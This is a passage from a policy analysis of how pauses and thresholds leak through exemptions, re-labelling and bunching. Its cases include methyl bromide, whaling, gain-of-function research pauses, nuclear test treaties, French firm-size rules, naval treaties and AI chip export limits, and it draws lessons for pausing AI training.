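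Farmers did not give up the gas quite as fast as these figures suggest, because some could use old stocks. American companies held 12,994 tonnes in 2004, more than the 9,553 tonnes the United States was allowed for critical uses in 2005. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns against treating the decline in approvals as direct evidence that users switched to alternatives.

The treaty also contains a true exemption, with no limit on methyl bromide used for quarantine and pre-shipment (treating goods to keep pests from crossing borders). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *2026 TEAP Progress Report* (2026) puts this use at about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, only about 20% less than a few years earlier. The panel expects many countries to need the gas against particular quarantine pests for a long time, but it finds several alternatives at least as effective for pre-shipment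 treatment. Exporters don't have to show that they have considered these alternatives.

If the aim of the phase-out was to keep methyl bromide out of the atmosphere, quarantine use counts as leakage. The phase-out ended other uses totaling about 62,000 tonnes a year, while quarantine use accounts for 8,000 tonnes. Leakage is therefore about 11% of the combined 70,000 tonnes, not counting unreported uses.

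Nurseries used both kinds of exception. The United States is the only country that classes fumigating soil for nursery crops as quarantine use, and its nurseries used up to 1,476 tonnes under that classification in 2009. Nurseries elsewhere had to seek critical-use waivers, so the Canadian nursery needed international approval for 2.85 tonnes. American nurseries appear to use less now, but the panel has no accurate figures.

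Use of an uncapped exemption can still fall if national rules discourage it. New Zealand cut its quarantine use of the gas from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024, partly by requiring exporters to capture it, which raised the cost of using it. Some of the fumigation moved to India, where the logs now arrive untreated.

### Who grants the exception

| Exception | Who decides | Test | Limit on the total | What is public |
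|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to the whaling moratorium | The whalers' own government | None | None in the treaty | Catches |
| Scientific whaling permit | The whalers' own government | Scientific research | None in the treaty | Permits and catches |
| Aboriginal whaling | The commission | Subsistence need | Catch limits | Limits and catches |
| Critical use of methyl bromide | All members, on expert advice | No feasible alternative, and market disruption | Tonnes per country and year | Requests, advice and decisions |
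| Quarantine use of methyl bromide | Each country | Pest control in trade | None | National totals |

Approved critical uses fell by more than 99.9% in 20 years, while whaling under scientific permits grew about sevenfold from 1986 to 2005. Outside review does not fully explain the difference. Farmers could often switch to another pesticide or growing method, and the treaty's fund paid for many developing countries to change. A government determined to keep its whaling industry had no substitute for whaling.

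Comparisons within each treaty are fairer, though not perfect. The aboriginal catch, which the commission limits, rose only from 357 whales in 1986 to 389 in 2005. But indigenous communities hunted mainly to feed themselves and had less reason to increase their catch than a national whaling programme did. The nursery growers are a better match because they used the same gas for the same purpose. The growers who had to apply for waivers phased it out.

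Publishing the decisions does not restrain a government that can ignore criticism. Members knew how many whales Iceland was killing, and the commission passed resolutions in 1987 and 1989 asking it to reconsider, but Iceland continued until the end of the 1989 season. Publication did help in Australia's case against Japan, because the judges could compare Japan's targets with its catches.

The main argument for letting members grant their own exceptions is that some would otherwise refuse to join, or would leave. Japan left five years after it lost in court, which gives this argument some support, but it then killed fewer whales than it had as a member. Keeping a country inside a pause achieves little if it requires an exception large enough to cover most of that country's activity.

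A developer that pauses its own work also decides on the exceptions. When Anthropic exempted safety work from a waiting period of its own, it was in the same position as a government issuing whaling permits to its own fleet. An outside reviewer would need a test that did not depend on the developer's motives, and the Court's approach would work. The reviewer could ask what the safety work was meant to find out and whether the amount of training was reasonable for that purpose.

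### An emergency waiver

Outside review can take up to three years, which is too slow for some requests. Suppose insects infest a country's main grain store after a poor harvest, and the only treatment available in time is methyl bromide, of which 15 tonnes are needed. Any sensible reviewer would approve the request, but the approval would come too late to save the grain.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a government issue its own emergency waiver, as Article VIII does, but limits the amount and requires outside review. The government can use up to 20 tonnes as soon as it notifies the treaty's secretariat. The secretariat and the expert panel then assess the use by the critical-use criteria, and the members consider their findings at the next meeting.

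The check comes too late to recover the gas, but it can affect how the next request is decided. If the panel records only that there was an emergency, an exporter with a delayed cargo can claim one too. The exporter's claim fails if the panel has recorded that people would have gone short of food and that no other treatment could have arrived in time. Reviewers should therefore publish the facts that justified a waiver, including any that would have led to a refusal if they had been different.

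The 20-tonne limit also needs revising as the ordinary exceptions shrink. It was about 0.1% of the critical uses approved for 2005, but more than five times the 3.9 tonnes approved for 2024. Decision IX/7 doesn't limit the number of emergencies, so if ten countries had each declared one in 2024, they could have used 200 tonnes. A shared annual limit would prevent this, and deducting emergency use from a country's later allowance would discourage weak claims. But a shared limit might be used up before a real emergency late in the year, so the members would need a way to raise it quickly.

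Suppose that, during a pause on AI training, a developer finds that criminals can use one of its released models to break into hospital computers, and that fixing the flaw requires more training than the pause allows. The case for a waiver is as strong as the case for saving the grain. But unlike fumigation, which ends when the insects are dead, retraining leaves the developer with a model that may be more capable in other ways. The waiver should let the developer release the repaired model but forbid using it as the starting point for further training until the pause ends.

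## Re-labelling the restricted activity

A developer that applies for a waiver admits that the pause covers its work. It can sometimes avoid applying by re-labelling the work, which means changing the description to fall outside the definition of the restricted activity while hardly changing the work itself.

A developer can re-label a restricted activity without lying. Suppose a government pauses the training of AI models "for commercial release", and a developer continues with a run it had already planned but now calls it research. That description is true if the developer hasn't decided whether to sell the model, but if it has already signed contracts with customers, the description is false and the developer is breaking the rule. If the developer instead dropped the planned run and trained a much smaller model to study how training goes wrong, that would be a real substitution and the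 pause would have worked.

Power companies have called rebuilding "routine maintenance", and governments have issued permits for "scientific" whaling. Both descriptions were at least partly true, which makes re-labelling hard to punish because inspectors may not find a false statement.

### Purpose, expectation and measurement

Definitions based on purpose are the easiest to get around. Many activities have more than one purpose, and the applicant chooses which to write down and can easily change it. The aerosol experiments, for example, served both atmospheric science and climate engineering.

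A definition can also depend on the results people expect from the work. This kind is harder to evade, because outsiders can compare a forecast with the evidence. But the applicant usually knows the work best and selects the evidence. The applicant also has a reason not to look too closely, since a small trial that revealed a danger would bring the rest of the project under the rule. And reasonable people can disagree about how likely a result must be to count as expected.

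A measured quantity, such as the yield of an explosion, stays the same whatever anyone calls the activity. People can escape a measured limit only by changing what they do, usually by making it smaller. But some quantities can only be measured after the activity has taken place.

### The pause on gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is uncontroversial, but some makes viruses more transmissible or more harmful. After safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for this work on 17 October 2014. The pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe lung diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the respiratory route. Researchers could still study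 naturally occurring strains, unless their tests could reasonably be anticipated to make those strains more dangerous. The government expected to replace the pause with a permanent policy in less than a year, but took more than three.

The test therefore depended on the expected result of the research. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for Congress written five weeks later, described the test as the "intent of the research". That version would have left out a scientist who only wanted to understand a virus but could foresee that the work would strengthen it, whereas the actual wording covered that scientist.

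In a set of questions and answers that November, the U.S. Government (2014) clarified that the pause did not cover computer modelling, routine flu surveillance, or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. Contractors had to stop any covered work, but for grant holders the government only withheld new funding and asked them to stop voluntarily in the meantime.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, initially identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. It wrote to the scientists in charge, asked them to assess whether the pause applied to their own work, and discussed the details with them before deciding. The 18 projects were a small part of the field. The NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year, according to Shea.

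The NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) also told staff that they could redirect a project to experiments that the pause did not cover. The pause worked as intended if scientists changed their experiments, but the notice contained no test for whether they had done so or had only re-labelled the work by changing the wording of their proposals.

Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* (2017) gives the final count, from press interviews with Francis Collins, then the NIH's director. The pause affected 21 projects already under way, and 10 of them, on flu or MERS, later received exceptions. The head of a funding agency could grant a written exception for research urgently needed to protect public health or national security. Collins said the other 11 projects were "probably obsolete" by the time the pause ended.

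If the ten exceptions went to ordinary research, the leakage rate was 10 out of 21, or 48%. If all ten projects were as urgent as the rule required, the pause was never meant to stop them and the rate was zero out of 11. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth. They also can't show re-labelling, because a project that officials placed outside the definition would not be among the 21.

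### The EcoHealth grant

One project that officials placed outside the definition became notorious. In May 2014 the NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study coronaviruses in bats. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where the Covid-19 pandemic later began. The viruses in the disputed experiments are too different genetically to have produced the pandemic virus. Even the campaign group U.S. Right to Know's otherwise very critical *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* acknowledges this.

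*The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the NIH's parent department, reports that EcoHealth submitted a progress report in May 2016. NIAID replied that the research, which involved hybrids of different coronaviruses, might fall under the pause, and asked for more information. EcoHealth answered on 8 June that the work on MERS-like viruses was highly unlikely to produce anything able to cause disease. It promised that if any hybrid grew better than a set benchmark, it would stop all experiments with that virus and inform NIAID immediately. On 7 July NIAID ruled that the pause did not apply, and made the promise a condition of the grant.

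U.S. Right to Know obtained emails from the weeks in between. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, had told NIAID that his partners in Wuhan had made two hybrids nine months earlier, in September 2015. He argued that the pause did not cover them because they were "SARS-like" viruses, not SARS, and because nobody had shown that the main strain used could infect people. NIAID's programme officer sent his reply to more than a dozen colleagues. One branch chief agreed that the SARS-like hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause", and several others answered that they had no concerns. When the ruling came, Daszak wrote that he was happy to hear the pause on his funding "has been lifted", although NIAID had ruled that the pause did not apply.

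The pause ended in December 2017, and NIAID reviewed the grant again under the framework that replaced it, with the same result. The terms for the grant's fifth year required EcoHealth to notify NIAID immediately if a hybrid grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain. EcoHealth's report on that year was due by the end of September 2019, but the NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 and received it that August. The agency concluded from the report that a hybrid had exceeded the limit.

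EcoHealth disputed that the experiment showed enhanced growth. It also said it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report, though the NIH could not establish whether the two reports covered the same experiment. The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with the NIH that a progress report does not count as immediate notice, but found no evidence that the NIH had ever defined "immediate". It recommended defining the term, and in July 2026 it still listed that recommendation as open.

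The audit deliberately left aside whether NIAID had classified the research correctly in the first place.

### Evasion, or a narrow rule correctly applied?

Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University scientist and prominent critic of such research, told U.S. Right to Know that the experiments clearly violated the pause. He called the "technically not covered" judgement a "deliberate misrepresentation" of a rule that named SARS viruses. Critics also point out that NIAID relied heavily on assurances from the organisation whose funding was at stake, and that some hybrids later harmed mice more than the original virus did. Daszak and Anthony Fauci, who headed NIAID at the time, testified to Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition.

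The defence rests on two arguments, and the one about names is weak. The government specified that "influenza" meant any influenza virus, but did not make clear whether "SARS viruses" included close relatives found in bats. But if a relative of SARS could become as dangerous as SARS, work on it posed the risk the pause was meant to prevent. US regulators later closed a similar gap in a different set of rules. In 2023, according to U.S. Right to Know, they added some SARS-like hybrids to the list of agents that laboratories need special approval to handle.

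The better argument is that nobody could reasonably have anticipated in 2016 that the hybrids would become more dangerous, and Daszak's letter cited a 2015 study that supported this. But U.S. Right to Know notes that he also cited a newer study without mentioning its conclusion that one group of these bat viruses could infect people directly. NIAID's staff could have looked up that conclusion themselves.

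The later result does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The result may also have come after the pause ended. The report that troubled the NIH covered June 2018 to May 2019, after the pause. EcoHealth dated the experiment to the year before, but only the first six and a half months of that year fell within the pause.

Whether a result can be "reasonably" anticipated also depends on whether people consider one experiment or the whole project. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project will produce ten hybrids, each with an independent 10% chance of exceeding the limit. A reviewer who considers them one at a time will judge each one unlikely to exceed it. But the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The pause applied to projects, so the combined chance should have mattered.

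On this evidence, NIAID's staff applied a loosely worded rule too trustingly. They probably weren't trying to evade the pause, since they raised the question themselves and wrote a limit into the grant. But an honest ruling can still let restricted work continue. If the chance of producing a more dangerous virus was high enough to need a special stop condition, it was probably high enough to justify waiting for the new policy.

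### The pause that began in 2025

The December 2017 framework applied to any pathogen, but only if the research would create, transfer or use one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017). A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). On 5 May, President Trump ordered its replacement and a new pause.

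The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any infectious agent or toxin. It defined this as research that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. Because the definition left out outcomes that were merely expected, even a very risky experiment would fall outside it if the scientist neither wanted nor obtained a more dangerous virus.

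Two days after the order, the NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and told grant holders to look for it in their existing work (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In June it gave them until the end of the month to finish looking (NIH, 2025). The order allowed agencies to make exceptions if they reported them to the White House, but the NIH announced that it would not accept requests for any.

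NIAID's staff and the NIH's leadership then disagreed about classification. The staff listed the projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged did not. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the NIH called this assessment inappropriate. The principal deputy director ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause and left the final decisions for later. The advocacy group Treatment Action Group counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them related to tuberculosis. It also reported a letter in which the deputy director flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension.

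Many scientists thought these suspensions went too far. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the suspended antibody studies had no direct connection with a pathogen, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. If the critics are right, the pause stopped work it was not meant to stop. A leakage rate does not measure this kind of error, and an agency could reduce leakage to zero by suspending everything.

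The order called for a permanent policy within 120 days. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Its definition once again takes expected results into account, by adding research with "a substantial risk" of achieving one of the outcomes.

| Rule | What it covers | What brings research under it | Who classifies |
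|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Reasonable anticipation of a more harmful or transmissible virus | The funding agency, after asking the scientist |
| 2017 framework | Any pathogen likely to be highly transmissible and virulent | Reasonable anticipation of creating, transferring or using an enhanced one | Agency staff, then a departmental review |
| 2025 pause | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seeking or achieving one of seven outcomes, with possible serious consequences | Grant holders and the funding agency |
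| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Seeking, achieving or having a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, with possible serious consequences | The scientist and institution, then the agency and an independent body |

The policy bans federal funding for research that meets the definition. If research might meet it, the independent body has to review the research and confirm that it does not. In an emergency, or where national security is at stake, agencies can ask for a review within 30 days, but the policy has no waiver like the one in 2014. Purely computational research is still allowed unless it involves a country or institution on a restricted list.

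The pause continued after the policy was published. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until agencies have issued their own guidance and set up the independent body. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the starting date. In September, 虎嗅网 reported that 40 suspended projects were still waiting.

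Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of such research, told the same outlet that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. The policy's text supports his view, because it still requires a forecast of whether research could have "significant negative societal consequences", and reviewers may weigh those consequences against the benefits of developing vaccines and treatments. Purpose therefore counts again, and a scientist who mentions a future vaccine may be reviewed more favourably than one who proposes the same experiment without mentioning one.

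### "Peaceful" nuclear explosions

Arms-control negotiators faced the same problem decades earlier. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, such as releasing natural gas or digging reservoirs. A nuclear device that digs a reservoir has much in common with a weapon. India called its first nuclear test, in May 1974, a peaceful explosion. Raja Ramanna, who led the work, said in 1997 that it was a bomb.

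In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons but left peaceful explosions to a later agreement. Without that agreement, either country could have tested a larger weapon and called it excavation. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976 therefore applied the same limit to any single peaceful explosion. Since a civilian label no longer permitted a larger explosion, neither government had to prove what the other intended.

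The label still had some value. Peaceful explosions could take place outside the weapons test sites, and a group of them could total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other side could distinguish the individual blasts and check that none exceeded 150 kilotons. The treaty gave the other side the right to send observers for groups above 150 kilotons.

The common limit did not end every argument. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit on weapons tests, while seismologists disagreed about how to calculate an explosion's yield from the tremor it caused. Better instruments and shared data can narrow a disagreement about yield, but not one about purpose.

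### Measured limits, stop rules and outside classifiers

A yield limit works well partly because engineers can predict roughly how large an explosion will be, and because a blast slightly over the limit does little more harm than one slightly under it. Neither is true of an altered virus, which already exists by the time anyone measures how dangerous it is. A pause on such research needs a forecast, but it can also include a measured limit at which the work has to stop.

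The gain-of-function rules have never included both a numerical threshold and a reporting deadline. The condition in EcoHealth's grant set a threshold but no deadline. The 2026 policy requires scientists to halt at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours if their research "may meet" the definition. It doesn't specify how much more harmful or transmissible a pathogen must become, so scientists have to make another judgement at the moment when stopping is most inconvenient.

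The rule should also fix in advance what scientists measure, when they measure it and what they compare it with. U.S. Right to Know reports that the hybrid in EcoHealth's last report exceeded the limit only at certain times during the experiment. A rule that applied the limit to every measurement would have covered this result, but one that applied it only to the final measurement might not have.

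The effect of a stop rule also depends on how much work it stops. NIAID's condition applied only to the virus that exceeded the benchmark, so EcoHealth could have kept testing the others. In the hypothetical project with ten hybrids, an average of one would exceed the limit if all ten were tested. Stopping the whole project at the first one would reduce that average only to 0.65. Most of the benefit of a stop rule comes from preventing further work on the dangerous strain, and such a rule cannot replace a careful decision about whether to begin.

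Stop rules suit AI training better in one respect, because a developer can test a model at fixed points during a training run and halt before anyone uses it. If a pause allowed "safety research" only while a model's scores stayed below a set level, the developer would gain little by re-labelling an ordinary run. Someone else would have to choose and run the tests, since the developer could otherwise pick tests that its model would do badly on.

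One way to prevent re-labelling before the work begins is to have someone other than the applicant classify it. Under the 2026 policy, scientists still make the first judgement, but they must sign it, their institution must certify it and the funding agency must check it. The independent body, whose members must have no conflicts of interest, may also audit statements that a project falls outside the rule, but no more than a quarter of them. A false statement carries a severe penalty of up to five years without federal funding for life sciences. This will deter lying more than re-labelling, because a scientist who has described the work accurately can argue that the classification was an honest judgement.

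Outside classifiers also make mistakes. An official who will be blamed for approving a dangerous experiment, but not for delaying a useful one, has good reason to suspend both. The suspended tuberculosis grants suggest that this happened in 2025. A short deadline limits the damage, and under the new policy the independent body should decide within 90 days where practicable. Publishing the reasons for each decision would also help scientists challenge suspensions and critics challenge approvals. The body must report on its recommendations every year, but the policy doesn't require anyone to publish scientists' statements that their projects fall outside the rule, and those projects would include any re-labelled research.

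## Thresholds and the activity that settles beneath them

A measured limit leaves less room for re-labelling than a stated purpose does, but it exempts everything below it. Suppose a country pauses construction of warehouses with 1,000 square metres or more of floor space because large warehouses bring too much lorry traffic. A builder who had planned 1,100 square metres can shrink the plan to 990, and one who had planned 1,900 can build two warehouses of 950 side by side. Another can build 990 square metres and make the warehouse taller, because the rule limits floor area but not height.

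These responses do different amounts of harm. The shrunken warehouse probably attracts about a tenth less traffic than the original plan would have. The pair attracts as much as one large warehouse would have, and the tall one may attract more.

The obvious remedy for splitting is to count neighbouring buildings with the same owner as one, but owners can then put the second building in a relative's name. A limit on the size of a single computing cluster, which some proposed AI treaties contain, has the same weakness. Improving whatever the threshold does not measure is harder to prevent, because the drafters have to guess what people will improve.

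### Counting the excess below a threshold

Economists call a surplus of cases just below a threshold "bunching". To measure it, they estimate how many cases there would have been just below it without the threshold. They set aside the data close to the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend the curve across the gap. They then subtract this estimate from the actual number of cases just below the threshold.

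Here is an invented set of permits from the year of the warehouse pause:

| Floor area (square metres) | Permits issued | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| 600–699 | 52 | 52 |
| 700–799 | 48 | 48 |
| 800–899 | 44 | 44 |
| 900–999 | 76 | 40 |

The trend falls by four permits per row, so it predicts 40 in the last row. The actual number was 76, an excess of 36. The excess could be 36 warehouses that builders shrank or 18 that they split in two, and we can't tell which from the count.

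Suppose builders had planned 150 large warehouses averaging 1,500 square metres, or 225,000 square metres in all. The 36 extra warehouses, at about 950 square metres each, total 34,200 square metres, so the leakage rate is 15%. If builders also made them 50% taller, they would have the same capacity as 51,300 square metres of ordinary warehouse, and the rate would be 23%. Bunching shows that people reacted to the limit, but it can miss much of what they gained, because the excess is 36 permits in both cases.

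Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, applied this method to Pakistani income tax returns from 2006 to 2008. They sorted taxpayers into bands 100 rupees wide and fitted a curve to the number in each band. Taxpayers who crossed into a higher bracket paid the higher rate on all of their income, a jump that economists call a notch. At a kink, the higher rate applies only to income above the cutoff. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews studies of both.

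A notch can make people worse off for earning more. If the rate rises from 10% to 11% at 500,000 rupees, someone earning exactly 500,000 keeps 450,000, while someone earning 501,000 keeps about 445,900. Nobody should want an income between 500,000 and about 505,600. Yet about 90% of the wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed whom Kleven and Waseem would have expected to leave such ranges stayed in them. They attribute this to obstacles such as inattention and the difficulty of changing one's income. They estimate that without these obstacles, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed.

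The length of a pause matters because a threshold, unlike an exemption for existing projects, may leak more each year as people learn about it and redesign their work. How fast this happens depends on who is responding. A large company with lawyers and engineers will adjust much faster than a wage earner who has never read the tax tables.

Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard versions of the method overestimated bunching among charities. The method also needs many cases, so a threshold that applies to a few dozen AI models would leave too few points for a reliable curve.

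### French firms with 49 employees

France imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. Among other things, they must set up a works council (an elected body that represents the staff), form a health and safety committee and share profits with their employees.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined the tax returns of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms falls fairly smoothly as size increases, except for a bulge that starts at about 46 employees and a sharp drop at 50. The shortage of firms above 50 is most marked up to about 58 employees. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47. The study estimated that the rules that apply from 50 employees cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour and cost France 3.4% of GDP,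 or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

The study also looked for the other two responses. The drop at 50 is smaller when the researchers add up all the subsidiaries of each business group, which suggests that some owners split their companies. Splitting does not explain the whole pattern, though, because independent firms show it too. Employees of firms just below the threshold worked about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650, and these firms invested more per worker. Both findings are consistent with managers getting more out of 49 people to avoid hiring a 50th.

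A simpler explanation for much of the bulge is that firms misreported their headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the headcount each firm declared on its tax return with one they rebuilt from payroll records. The peak at 49 disappears in the rebuilt figures. The share of firms declaring too few employees jumps from about 50% to 70% as true size reaches 50. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, as one would expect if they were aiming for 49.

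Firms risk little by under-reporting their headcount. An incorrect headcount on a tax return brings no tax penalty, and the headcount that legally triggers the duties is hard for outsiders to calculate, so unions and employees tend to rely on the published figure. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared size passes 49.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, because France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009 and firms had no reason to misreport hours or investment. But a false headcount could produce some of the same evidence, because dividing a firm's investment by too few workers inflates investment per worker. Their better argument is that payroll data gave similar cost estimates, since their method relies mainly on the lower number of firms at all sizes above 50, not the spike at 49. The longer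 paper by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compares firms on either side of the threshold and suggests that the threshold has only limited effects on their growth.

The cost of the rules remains in dispute, but the peak at 49 employees looks mostly like false reporting. Thousands of firms appeared to stay small to avoid a works council, but many of them had grown and avoided it anyway. Under a pause, staying small would be lawful leakage, while declaring a false size would be a violation.

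### Cruisers built up to the limit

In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to abandon their programmes for building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), with a few exceptions. The United States could finish two ships, Britain could build two new ones, and France and Italy could start some from 1927 (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). Otherwise, capital ship construction largely stopped for ten years, and the London treaty of 1930 extended the stop to 1936 for most replacements (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps).

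The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, traces these figures to Britain's existing Hawkins class of cruisers. Britain also thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the negotiators set no limit on the number of ships below the threshold.

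Navies soon built up to the limit. A 1925 newspaper report in the Papers Past archive noted that naval experts were putting as much speed and striking power as they could into ships of this size, and predicted a new naval race. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1931) criticised the treaty for creating a type of ship that no navy could do without, although the First World War had given European navies no reason to want it. Experience in that war had favoured smaller, faster cruisers with 6-inch guns. The new cruisers were too slow to catch the fastest of these and too weak to fight battleships. According to the article, navies built them because they were the most powerful ships allowed in their class and because other navies had them.

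A rough calculation shows how much shipbuilding moved below the threshold. According to the article, the world had seven battle cruisers and ten times as many treaty cruisers, or about 70. At 10,000 tons each, the treaty cruisers total 700,000 tons, as much as 20 battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. But they could not replace 20 battleships. The weight of a shell rises roughly with the cube of its diameter, so a battleship's 16-inch shell weighed about eight times as much as a cruiser's 8-inch shell, and a cruiser had far thinner armour.

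Whether the cruisers count as leakage depends on the treaty's purpose. As a pause on battleships, it leaked very little. But in the preamble the signatories also promised to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament", and according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, the cruisers increased naval spending all round.

The London treaty of 1930 also limited the number of cruisers with 8-inch guns. Japan and the United States then designed large cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, which fired smaller shells at a faster rate. Japan and Italy also cheated by building several cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit, much as French firms with 52 employees declared 49.

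The biggest change came from carrier aircraft, which the treaty hardly measured. It limited the size and total tonnage of aircraft carriers, and let countries convert a few unfinished capital ships into carriers, but it did not limit how far or how fast their aircraft could fly. By the Second World War, these aircraft could sink a battleship from well beyond the range of its guns. The treaty isn't much to blame for this, since aircraft would have improved without it.

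### Missiles with more warheads

In May 1972, as part of the SALT I talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Interim Agreement that froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both sides could check compliance because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and satellites could not count them because they were inside the missile's nose cone.

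The United States had already begun to fit its missiles with several warheads, each able to strike a different target, and it continued to do so under the freeze. The table shows its missiles in about 1978, when it had finished most of the conversion. It had the same number of launchers as in 1972.

| Missile | Launchers | Separate targets per missile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
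| Minuteman II and Titan II | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Poseidon (on submarines) | 496 | about 10 | 4,960 |
| Polaris (on submarines) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| All | 1,710 | – | about 7,270 |

With one target per missile, as before 1970, the same launchers could have struck 1,710 targets. By American estimates from the time, which include bombs carried by aircraft, the United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 and 8,500 in 1977, while the Soviet total rose from about 2,500 to 4,000.

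The agreement also barred converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, and limited increases in silo size to 10–15%. But the two sides never agreed on a figure that separated light from heavy. The Soviet Union replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which carried six warheads and roughly three times the payload.

The launcher limit was only partly responsible for these warheads. The United States put its first multiple-warhead Minuteman III into service in 1970, two years before the agreement, and it left multiple warheads out of the deal partly because it was ahead. But the freeze made them more attractive, because adding warheads was now the main way to expand a missile force.

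The United States signed SALT II in 1979 but never ratified it. The treaty was meant to close the gap by limiting the number of missiles with multiple warheads. To avoid arguments about what was inside each missile, it counted a missile as carrying multiple warheads if any missile of its type had been tested with them.

### Chips below the export limits

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Export controls aren't a pause, but they use thresholds in the same way. The rule applied only to chips that passed two limits. The first was 4,800 on a score for arithmetic speed, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it worked on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

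Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for China, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it similarly modified its newer H100 to make the H800 for China, reducing the data rate from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

How much this slowed the buyer down depends on the job. Suppose that training a model on A100s takes 100 days, and the chips spend 80 of them on arithmetic and 20 on exchanging data, one after the other. On A800s the exchange takes 30 days, so the job takes 110. A 100-day job on H100s, divided the same way, takes 125 days on H800s. Good engineers can reduce the delay by making the chips calculate and communicate at the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this when it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s,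 according to its technical report of December 2024.

In October 2023 the United States dropped the limit on data exchange. It kept the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance, and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density measure, a buyer could get around the limit by buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of their other features. Some chips that scored 2,400 or more also needed one, as did some that scored as low as 1,600 if their density was high.

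The A800 and H800 were now well above the limit, so Nvidia designed the H20. It scored 2,368, just below 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below the relevant limit of 3.2. This time, staying below the threshold greatly reduced the chip's capability. The H20 did arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, so a job that took 100 days on H100s would take about 555 days on the same number of H20s. A buyer could make up for this only by buying and powering several times as many chips.

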